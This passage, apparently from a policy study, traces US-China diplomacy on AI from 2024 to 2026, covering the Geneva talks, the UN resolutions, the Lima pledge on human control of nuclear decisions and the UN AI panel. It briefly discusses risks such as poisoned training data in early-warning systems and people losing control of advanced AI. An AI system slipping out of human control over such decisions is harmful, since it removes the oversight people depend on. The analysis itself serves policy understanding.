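According to another article in Geopolitechs, this choice suggests that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, much as it saw talks on climate change, and that it saw AI safety as secondary. The rest of the Chinese delegation makes the contrast less sharp. It included the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the main economic planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Several of these bodies make or enforce China's AI policy. The published lists do not show whether they sent people who could discuss frontier model testing.

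### Two accounts of one meeting

Each government published its own account the next day. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) described the discussion as "candid and constructive". The Americans had stressed that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for both developing and developed countries to benefit, and had spoken of building global consensus "on that basis". The resolution that China had co-sponsored eight weeks before used the same vocabulary. The Americans also "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but the White House gave no examples.

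The Chinese account appeared in English in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN that the Chinese government's website carried. It described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive". It said China had told the Americans that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair" and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it. China had also stated its "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression" in AI, a phrase translated as "restrictions and pressure" in the Associated Press story that PBS carried. In either translation, China was protesting against measures such as the chip controls.

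The two accounts agree on little except that the delegations discussed the risks of AI and how to manage them. Neither government mentioned the other's complaint (China's about restrictions, the US's about misuse). Only the Chinese account includes a joint conclusion, that both sides recognized "both opportunities and risks" in AI and would keep implementing what the two presidents had agreed. The closest American equivalent is a sentence about keeping lines of communication open, which the White House presented as its own view.

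The Geneva talks therefore fail the first test of depth, because the two governments did not publish the same substance. The failure is modest, since the organizers had promised no results. But the Americans had wanted to discuss technical risks, and by most later accounts there was little such discussion.

### Why no second round followed

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, went to China in August and met Wang Yi, the foreign minister. According to the Chinese readout, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The two countries held no formal AI dialogue in the two years after Geneva, according to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should jointly advance AI safety"), an article by a Tsinghua University scholar (Xiao,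 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) draws on four participants in the Geneva talks. They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan said in an interview for the same article that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

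*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) blames the failure on mismatched delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from the controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also blames the mismatch and recommends that each side pair senior officials with specialists. It describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but neither government's account mentions military uses, and the American briefing beforehand referred to the risks of advanced systems in general.

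These explanations all come from American publications, and most of the named witnesses are American. The Chinese readout confirms that China objected to the restrictions, but not that Chinese officials dismissed the idea of losing control of AI, which Xi's own initiative had raised seven months earlier. Perhaps the Chinese diplomats saw "human control" as a good phrase for a declaration rather than a problem to work on. They may also have thought it unwise to discuss the limits of Chinese models with officials whose government was trying to hold those models back.

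The dispute over chips was relevant to the agenda. American officials wanted to keep safety separate from export controls, on the grounds that the controls protected US security, while a dangerous model threatened both countries regardless of who had the better chips. A Chinese official could reply that the two subjects were hard to separate. Developers need advanced chips to build frontier models, and the United States was restricting the sale of those chips while proposing to discuss what such models should not be able to do. Any limit on capabilities would come while the United States was ahead, so China could reasonably fear that it would preserve the American lead.

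One way to connect the subjects was a trade that Singer calls "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease its export controls and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says the idea was rejected in 2024 and deserved to be rejected again in 2026. Such a bargain would be uneven, because an outsider can count exported chips but would find it much harder to confirm that a Chinese laboratory had made its models safer, and a country cannot easily take back chips it has sold.

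MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to share its methods for testing models and reducing risks without asking for a concession in return, and to discuss export controls elsewhere, if at all. They also say Washington should not use safety talks as another way to limit Chinese AI, which addresses part of the Chinese complaint. This might have made the Geneva agenda easier to accept, but the export controls would have remained, and Chinese officials had little reason to drop the subject in the one official meeting devoted to AI.

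The timing did not help either, because the delegations met less than six months before a US presidential election and Beijing could not know whether the next administration would honor an agreement. A week after the meeting, Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2024), published a commentary warning that a Trump administration might suspend bilateral talks on AI.

### The Chinese resolution of July

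On July 1, just under seven weeks after the Geneva talks, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, also without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered 78/311, is about helping developing countries build and use AI. "Capacity-building" covers training, equipment, research partnerships and policy advice.

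China's June 25 draft resolution in the UN General Assembly lists 28 original sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, all long at odds with Washington. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were original sponsors of both this draft and the American one. The United States later joined as a co-sponsor, returning the support China had given the American resolution in March.

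China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two resolutions as complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building (Lederer, 2024, *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Associated Press). This description is accurate and was also convenient for China, which could present its resolution as the practical part of a program that Washington had already accepted.

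The table compares the main passages.

| Subject | March resolution, led by the United States | July resolution, led by China |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", and also privacy-preserving and responsible | the same five adjectives, without privacy-preserving or responsible |
| Dangers | a list including bias, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors | "potential risks and challenges", with no list |
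| Human rights | states should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | human rights "must be respected", along with the UN Charter |
| Digital divide | resolves to bridge the divides "between and within countries" | the same promise, plus cooperation on capacity-building |
| Technology transfer | "on mutually agreed terms" | "on mutually agreed terms" |
| Testing and incidents | testing before deployment, and reports from users and outsiders | no provision |
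| Military AI | outside the text | outside the text |

China's drafters reaffirmed the March resolution in their preamble and reused much of its language. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appears throughout the July text. The Biden administration had used it often, including in the title of its executive order on AI. China also kept the words "in full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". It could easily keep them because its text dropped the call to stop using systems that violate those rights. The text also left out the reference to privacy, which had a similar effect, whether or not that was the reason for the omission.

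The United States accepted more language that was new to it. Under one passage, states "should enjoy equal opportunities" to design, develop and use AI. Xi's 2023 initiative had made the stronger claim of an equal right to do so. The resolution also balances these opportunities with respect for intellectual property, a long-standing American concern. Another passage covers the benefits of open-source software and open models "as well as the potential risks". Beijing liked the reference to benefits, and people in Washington who worried about misuse could point to the reference to risks.

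Two other passages are relevant to export controls, though they don't mention them. The Assembly called for "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It also noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI's development. A Chinese diplomat could cite both passages against the chip controls. An American diplomat could answer that the controls are lawful, and that the call for a fair business environment covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which leaves room to refuse sales on security grounds. The wording doesn't settle this dispute, which is presumably why both governments could sponsor it.

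China did not get everything it wanted in the July resolution. In Geneva it had described the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, but the resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, where the UN already had one. On AI governance, the General Assembly said only that developing countries should have a meaningful part in international discussions.

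Neither resolution covers military AI, so the wording the two governments found easiest to agree on leaves out their most dangerous uses of the technology. The Chinese text makes the exclusion twice in one sentence, adding that it "does not touch" military development or use. Both governments had reasons to want the exclusion, since each was adopting AI in its armed forces and neither wanted a resolution about civilian AI cited against it in an argument about drones. Thomas-Greenfield did say she hoped the talks behind the March text would be a model for discussions of military AI.

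### What the exchange of support cost

Supporting each other's resolution required very little of the two governments. The recommendations are full of qualifications such as "where appropriate" and "in line with their national priorities", and the Chinese resolution doesn't specify an amount of aid. It asks the UN secretary-general to write a report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties of developing countries. The United States kept its chip controls and China kept its surveillance systems. On the tests of depth, both texts are weak on precision and even weaker on policy change.

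But each government could just as easily have let the other's resolution pass without supporting it, and few people outside the United Nations would have noticed. It could also have proposed hostile amendments or forced a vote, as rivals there often do. Neither government did any of these things, in March or after the unpleasant meeting in May, which suggests that each thought the other's program tolerable and saw some advantage in being seen to help.

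Much of that advantage came from third countries. Both governments wanted developing countries to use their technology and to regard them as generous, and refusing to sponsor a resolution about closing the digital divide would have looked bad to those countries. This motive would lead each government to support the other's resolution even if they agreed about nothing else. It explains why they could cooperate in New York and not in Geneva, where they had no third countries to win over and the dispute about chips was harder to avoid.

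The co-sponsorship is therefore good evidence that both governments accepted a common vocabulary for civilian AI, but the texts leave out AI's gravest dangers, so it does little to show that the governments shared a view of them. As a practical follow-up, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting on capacity-building, which UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* describes as a way to help countries understand AI and share its benefits. The Trump administration later opposed UN work on AI, which Washington had previously supported.

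### The Global Digital Compact

Both resolutions were partly preparation for a larger negotiation over the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments by UN members on digital technology. Thomas-Greenfield had said the March resolution should complement work on the compact, and in July the Assembly said it looked forward to discussing capacity-building as part of that work. World leaders adopted the compact on September 22, 2024, and neither the US nor the Chinese government blocked it. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad program for reforming international cooperation.

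In the compact, UN members promised to create two institutions for AI. An independent scientific panel, drawn from many disciplines and regions, would assess the technology's risks and opportunities. A global dialogue would bring together governments and other interested groups to discuss how to govern AI. UN members left the panel's size, the choice of its experts and the dialogue's format for later negotiation.

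These promises were easier to check than anything in the two resolutions, because outsiders could see whether the panel and the dialogue were created. They also suited both governments for a time. The Biden administration could support an expert body that would assess evidence but not regulate. For China, the dialogue was a step toward the central role it wanted the United Nations to have.

The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. China's ambassador to the UN there, Jia Guide, addressed it on "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The theme would have fit either of the 2024 resolutions, but by then the US government had turned against the UN process it had helped start.

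## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerned a possible use of military AI, which both of the UN resolutions that the United States and China co-sponsored that year had excluded.

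It was Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents, because Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier. They disagreed about many other issues. Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure and China's support for Russia's defense industry. Xi criticized the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of strict controls on a small number of advanced technologies.

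### The wording in English and Chinese

According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Chinese readout, which Xinhua issued the same day, the two heads of state held that "应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定" ("they should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons").

Chinese grammar also allows a second reading, "they should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which is a little broader because it covers the use of the weapons as well as the decision. The official English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs removes the ambiguity. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words as the White House, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. The two governments therefore published statements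 with the same substance, which they had failed to do after the Geneva talks six months earlier.

Both governments put the sentence in a passage about AI, but neither mentioned AI in the sentence itself. Xinhua's English-language news story *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI" after "human control". Leaving AI out of the sentence was useful because the governments did not have to define the technology, and because an older program that launched missiles by a fixed rule would violate the principle as clearly as a modern AI model would.

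According to the White House, the presidents also recognized a need to "address the risks of AI systems", make AI safer, cooperate more with other countries and promote "AI for good for all". They also stressed the need to weigh the potential risks carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

China's main readout included the parts about cooperation and AI for good, but left out risk, safety and military AI. The foreign ministry's spokesperson covered these later the same day in a separate account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). According to it, the presidents affirmed the need to "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" and to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. China had no obvious reason to object to the military wording, since Xi had called for prudence about military AI in his initiative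 of October 2023. The omission may simply reflect China's usual framing, which puts cooperation and shared benefits in the text most people would read and the dangers in the text for specialists.

### Where the idea came from

The United States had planned for several years to seek this commitment. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, recommended that Washington publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended pressing Russia and China to make similar statements. According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, human authorization was already US policy, because using nuclear weapons required the president's explicit approval.

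The commission compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, where two parties acting in their own interest both end up worse off. Each nuclear power is safer if none of them lets a machine decide on a launch. But a government that suspects its rival has automated the decision may fear that its own people will react too slowly, and may automate too. A public promise can reduce this fear if the other side believes it, even if nobody can check it.

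The United States, Britain and France have jointly promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They made this commitment in 2022 in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have since repeated it in almost the same words, including in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which a French diplomat delivered at the United Nations for all three. The commitment covers much more than the later Lima sentence, because it applies to the information that reaches a leader and to what happens after the leader decides.

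China was reluctant to join. In September 2024, nearly 100 countries sent officials to Seoul for a summit on military AI, separate from the AI safety summit held there in May. The summit's nonbinding "Blueprint for Action" included wording on nuclear weapons close to that of the 2022 commitment. China attended but did not endorse the document, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that about 60 countries did endorse it, and that the White House had disclosed that China had earlier refused to make such a commitment.

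Xi accepted the Lima sentence only two months after the Seoul summit. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's security adviser, whether Beijing's position had changed and why. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making. Asked again about the negotiation, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The White House transcript therefore places the agreement in the year between the Woodside and Lima summits but does not explain how the two sides reached it. The bargaining probably did not take place at the official AI talks in Geneva, which are not believed to have addressed nuclear decisions (VOV World, 2024).

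The Seoul blueprint referred to "all actions" concerning nuclear use, while the Lima sentence refers only to "the decision", so China could have objected to the first and accepted the second without changing its position. It may also have preferred a statement between two presidents to a document that dozens of other governments, most without nuclear weapons, had helped write. The Seoul blueprint also dealt with military AI in general, so China may have had objections unrelated to nuclear weapons. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons mattered most.

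### Where AI can enter a nuclear decision

A decision to use nuclear weapons depends on a chain of equipment and people that specialists call nuclear command, control and communications. AI could take over part of the work at every link.

The chain begins with warning sensors. Satellites look for the heat of a missile launch, and radars track objects in flight. An AI system could pick out the pattern of an attack faster than an analyst, but no country has data from a real nuclear war to train one on. In a commentary for RSIS, Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system may do well in simulations and still raise false alarms in real operations.

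The next step, data fusion, combines readings from many sensors into a single assessment. AI could make nuclear war less likely at this step. If a satellite registers reflected sunlight as a launch, a system that also checks the radar data might reject the alarm. This is why NSCAI supported using AI for early warning and sensor fusion, while insisting that only humans authorize a launch. But an error in the combined assessment is harder to notice than an error in one sensor. An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system overlooks certain threats, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that such tampering might stay hidden until a crisis.

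AI could prepare options for leaders by predicting what an enemy will do, choosing targets and ranking possible responses. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, described this use in a speech to Nobel laureates in July 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warned that the speed AI allows could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision. A president choosing from a short list of options in a crisis depends heavily on the people or AI systems that decided what to leave off it.

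After a leader orders a launch, the order has to reach the crews, who must confirm that it is genuine. AI could route the order through damaged communication networks or check the codes that authenticate it. A more radical system could carry out the order itself, without a crew. NSCAI noted that some leaders might want this because they trust machines more than people to carry out the order. Such a leader would still control the decision, but would have removed the officers who could question or refuse it.

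The last link is the delivery system, meaning the missile, aircraft or underwater vehicle that carries the warhead. Software has guided missiles for decades without controlling the decision to use them. A weapon that travels for hours or days and can change its target on the way is a more difficult case, because it might select a target that its commander never considered.

The table shows how the Lima sentence and the 2022 commitment apply to each step, on a plain reading of the words.

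| Step | What AI could do | Lima sentence | Commitment of the US, Britain and France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | identify a possible launch | does not apply | requires human involvement if the warning is critical to the decision |
| Data fusion | combine readings into one assessment | does not apply | same |
| Options for leaders | predict, plan and rank responses | does not apply while a person makes the choice | same |
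| Decision to launch | choose to use a weapon | requires human control | requires human control |
| Transmission of orders | route, check or carry out an order | applies only if a machine issues an order that no person gave | requires human involvement in critical actions |
| Delivery systems | steer, or select a new target | unclear if the weapon can change its target | requires human involvement in critical actions |

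The US military already uses AI in some of the work that the Lima statement doesn't cover. Kimball quoted the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission. The commander was referring to the analysis of "vast data streams". That use, as described, is consistent with the promise made in Lima.

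### A launch that the sentence permits

A hypothetical case shows how much the sentence allows. At 3:00 a.m., an AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports 40 missiles heading for a country's capital and missile bases. It estimates a 97 percent probability that the attack is real and predicts the first impact at 3:25. A second system drafts three responses and ranks an immediate strike first, because the country could lose most of its missiles if it waits.

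Officers wake the president and begin briefing her at 3:06. She asks whether the warning is reliable, and they tell her that the system has never produced a false alarm at this level of confidence. At 3:13 she approves the first option. The warning of 40 missiles is false because the software has misread a pattern that did not appear in its training data.

The president understood what she was ordering and could have refused, and no machine would have launched anything without her. Her government could therefore truthfully say that it had maintained human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a machine had supplied her main evidence and her list of options, and she had seven minutes to find a reason to doubt them. Mennesson and Harjani likewise note that people under pressure may rely too much on an AI recommendation because it appears more objective than a human one.

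The 2022 commitment would also require someone to be involved in identifying the attack, since that was an action critical to informing the decision. But the three governments have not defined "involvement", and an officer who glances at the screen and passes on the result might meet the requirement.

A false alarm during the Cold War shows why people matter at this earlier stage. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he judged the report to be false. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons, so a government could replace an officer in his role with software and still comply with the Lima statement.

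A computer that launched nuclear weapons because the president had not answered the telephone would clearly violate the statement. It is less clear whether the statement excludes a standing order, signed years earlier, that lets a computer launch if it detects nuclear explosions in the capital and loses contact with the leadership. A defender of that system could argue that a human made the decision in advance. The more natural reading is that nobody controls the decision when the machine acts, but the two governments did not settle the point.

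### Does the statement matter?

The main argument for the statement's importance is that it was China's first of the kind, according to reports at the time, including WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xi also made the statement himself, after months in which China had resisted any talks on nuclear arms, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

Sullivan presented the statement as a modest first step. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward principle to build on. He did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. He described a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which covers the practices countries use to avoid mistakes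 and miscalculations, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

Critics can reply that the statement changed nothing. Human control was already American policy in 2021, according to NSCAI, and the Biden administration had included an explicit prohibition on automating the decision in a national security memorandum the month before the Lima meeting. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, since a machine that could start a nuclear war would take away their most important power. If neither government wanted to automate the decision, neither gave anything up by making the promise.

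This criticism is more convincing about the United States than about China. Washington had published its policy several times, so Beijing learned nothing new from the Lima sentence. Beijing had published much less about how its nuclear command works, and NSCAI had written that it was unclear whether China shared American concerns about automation. Even if Xi only described what China was already doing, he told American planners something they had not heard from a Chinese leader before.

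Neither government can check whether the other is keeping this commitment. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but they cannot show whether a launch order needs a person's approval. That depends on software and procedures inside some of the most secret systems a government owns. Even if an inspector examined them, engineers could change the software the next day. NSCAI accepted in 2021 that commitments of this kind "would not be verifiable" but recommended them anyway because it thought they could still have a calming effect.

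That is a reasonable defense of a promise that both sides already want to keep, but it is weaker in a crisis, when each government has a motive to prepare for the worst and trusts the other's word least. The statement would have been stronger with follow-up, such as a meeting where officers from each side described the steps between a warning and an order. The presidents announced neither such a meeting nor a definition of human control. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

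### Human control after Lima

In December 2024, weeks after the Lima statement, Congress included a provision in the annual defense act stating as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision therefore covers the transmission and execution of orders, which the Lima sentence mostly leaves out, but it creates no penalties or inspections. It is milder than a bipartisan bill introduced in 2023, which would have barred federal spending on autonomous systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control but did not become law.

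In 2025, Mexico proposed a United Nations resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on December 1, with 118 states in favor, 9 against and 44 abstaining. The United States voted against it, as did Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three others, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no state with nuclear weapons supported the resolution.

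The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of the whole of nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. This demand is broader than the Lima sentence, though it may look weaker at first. In the invented case above, a government would have complied with the Lima sentence but had trouble showing that it had maintained oversight of the warning system. The Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to publish national policies that affirm the principle.

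The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but in the same statement they repeated their own commitment to human control. They were therefore willing to promise human involvement at nearly every step, but did not want the Assembly to demand it. Publishing a policy would have required little of the United States, because it already had one. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. China abstained, for reasons that Mennesson and Harjani describe as similar to those of the other nuclear powers.

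Some supporters of the resolution shared part of this criticism. Switzerland voted in favor but said that the drafters had not addressed what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons, and could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of war. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the original text much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, only for them to "turn their back". Both explanations appear in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of the debate. The votes show that the agreement in Lima did little to help with the next step. The two governments had endorsed human control in one sentence, but a year later neither voted for a text that applied it to the systems behind the decision.

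The Trump administration has nonetheless reaffirmed the principle in the joint statement with Britain and France of October 31, 2025, which is worded more strongly than the Lima sentence. However, that statement was a promise among allies and did not refer to what Biden and Xi had agreed. By abstaining, China neither repeated nor withdrew what Xi had said. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI was an irreversible trend whose responsible use mattered to everyone's security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions more generally, according to remarks by Bessent reported in Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent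 says* (2026).

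## Which shared positions survived the change of US administration, 2025 to early 2026

Trump returned to the White House on January 20, 2025. The Bletchley Declaration, the two UN resolutions of 2024 and the Lima statement dated from Biden's presidency and did not bind the new administration. Over the next thirteen months, it refused to sign one international text on AI, let a second pass but later voted against carrying it out, and endorsed two more. China supported all four. The US position therefore almost entirely determined whether the two governments shared a text on civilian AI, and the two texts the US endorsed contain very little about risk.

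### The Paris statement

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, was the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Its closing statement lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). China signed it, but the United States did not. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also declined to sign (DW, 2025).

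The signatories of the Paris statement called for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", the phrase both governments had sponsored in the 2024 UN resolutions. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. But they left out Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm, the strongest sentence the US had shared with China, so the US was not rejecting that warning when it declined to sign. The only specific risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on "information integrity", meaning whether people can trust what they read and see. Most of the statement is about digital divides, jobs, energy use and open AI models.

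According to the Spectator's transcript, Vice President JD Vance, speaking for the United States, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, which Adamson and Madhani (2025) described in the Associated Press as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. His remarks explain the administration's general attitude better than they explain its refusal to sign the statement, since the statement imposes no rules on any company.

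China sent Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier, to Paris as Xi's special representative. He ranked well above Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister it had sent to Bletchley. Zhang said China was willing to work with others to "promote development, safeguard security, share achievements" in AI, according to China's State Council (2025). The Paris statement suited these aims, since its signatories wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity, favored open models and supported a larger role for the United Nations. China could sign it without changing any policy, so its signature is weak evidence of how seriously it took AI's dangers.

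### The UN panel and the American silence

The signatories in Paris had also reaffirmed the Global Digital Compact's commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both by resolution on August 26, 2025, and set the panel's size at 40 experts.

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus, which the United States could have prevented by demanding a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against that text, with 114 states in favor and 19 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Americans were evidently willing to object alone, yet the UN's summary of the meeting includes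 no American objection to the AI resolution.

American officials already had grounds to object. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a task for the government. The officials may have thought that the panel and the dialogue were not yet worth opposing, since the panel had no members and the dialogue had no date. Whatever their reason, they agreed only in the weakest sense, by not objecting.

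China supported the resolution more actively, although it spoke through a bloc. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, urged every delegation to back the resolution as a "balanced and forward-looking foundation". He said the group had shown considerable flexibility in the negotiations but had not given up its main demands, which were help with capacity-building and a real role for developing countries in AI governance. He justified the new institutions more by fairness between countries than by protection from dangerous AI.

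### Two speeches at the Security Council

The United States broke its silence four weeks later, on September 24, 2025, when South Korea chaired a Security Council debate on AI and the Chinese and American representatives spoke one after the other. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, shows how much the two governments had come to disagree about the dangers named at Bletchley.

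Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, had briefed the council earlier in the session. He said that researchers did not know how to control the most advanced systems reliably, and warned that people might irreversibly lose control of AI if its capabilities kept growing without scientific guarantees of safety. He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small.

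Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, repeated much of Xi's 2023 initiative, including its points about human control, military prudence and misuse by terrorists and criminals. He also said that countries should prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He criticized "decoupling" and technological barriers, welcomed the new panel and dialogue, and wanted the UN to have a central role.

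Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, spoke next and rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. He did not mention the Bletchley Declaration, but he dismissed the concern behind its warning of catastrophe.

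The Paris statement had covered all three subjects, at least mildly. Its signatories supported inclusion and gender equality, AI that is sustainable for "people and the planet", and continued work on AI safety. They also backed the UN institutions. Kratsios's list explains the decision in Paris more convincingly than a fear of regulation does, although he was not explaining that decision, because the statement did not propose regulation.

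Kratsios said that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence, create destabilizing effects" and strengthen systems of political control. Both governments therefore still warned about misuse, although Ma had terrorists and criminals in mind and Kratsios seemed to be thinking mostly of authoritarian states. Only Ma still spoke about keeping control of the technology.

However, China gave that part of the speech little publicity. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), reduced the passages on human control, autonomous weapons and terrorism to a phrase about "security and controllability". It kept Ma's opposition to protectionism and his support for the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The summary therefore contained more about China's dispute with the United States than about its view of AI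 risk.

### The vote on the panel's members

By February 2026 the UN secretary-general had chosen 40 experts for the AI panel, and the General Assembly had to appoint them. The Assembly often approves such lists without a vote, but on February 12 the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. China voted in favor, Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

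The American delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". Her objection seems to have extended beyond the choice of experts, since she called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel and abstained only because it objected to the expert nominated by Russia.

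The panel cannot regulate. Its task is to publish an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. An American official could object that governments often agree on findings first and rules later, and that findings with the UN's authority would make it harder for Washington to reject the rules. That prediction is reasonable, but the objection is to what might follow from the panel, not to the powers it has.

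China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Meeting these requests would mean the experts spent more time on who has access to AI and less on catastrophic risk. The two governments therefore took opposite sides in the vote on the panel, but the vote did not show that they disagreed about the dangers the panel would study.

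The Global Dialogue began with a ceremonial session of the General Assembly in New York on September 25, 2025, the day after the Security Council debate. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that delegates discussed AI's social, economic and scientific effects but not its military uses. The first full meeting was in Geneva in July 2026. According to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, the panel's experts brought a preliminary report to the meeting, and Bengio, by then one of the panel's two leaders, said that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests were largely setting the speed and direction of AI development.

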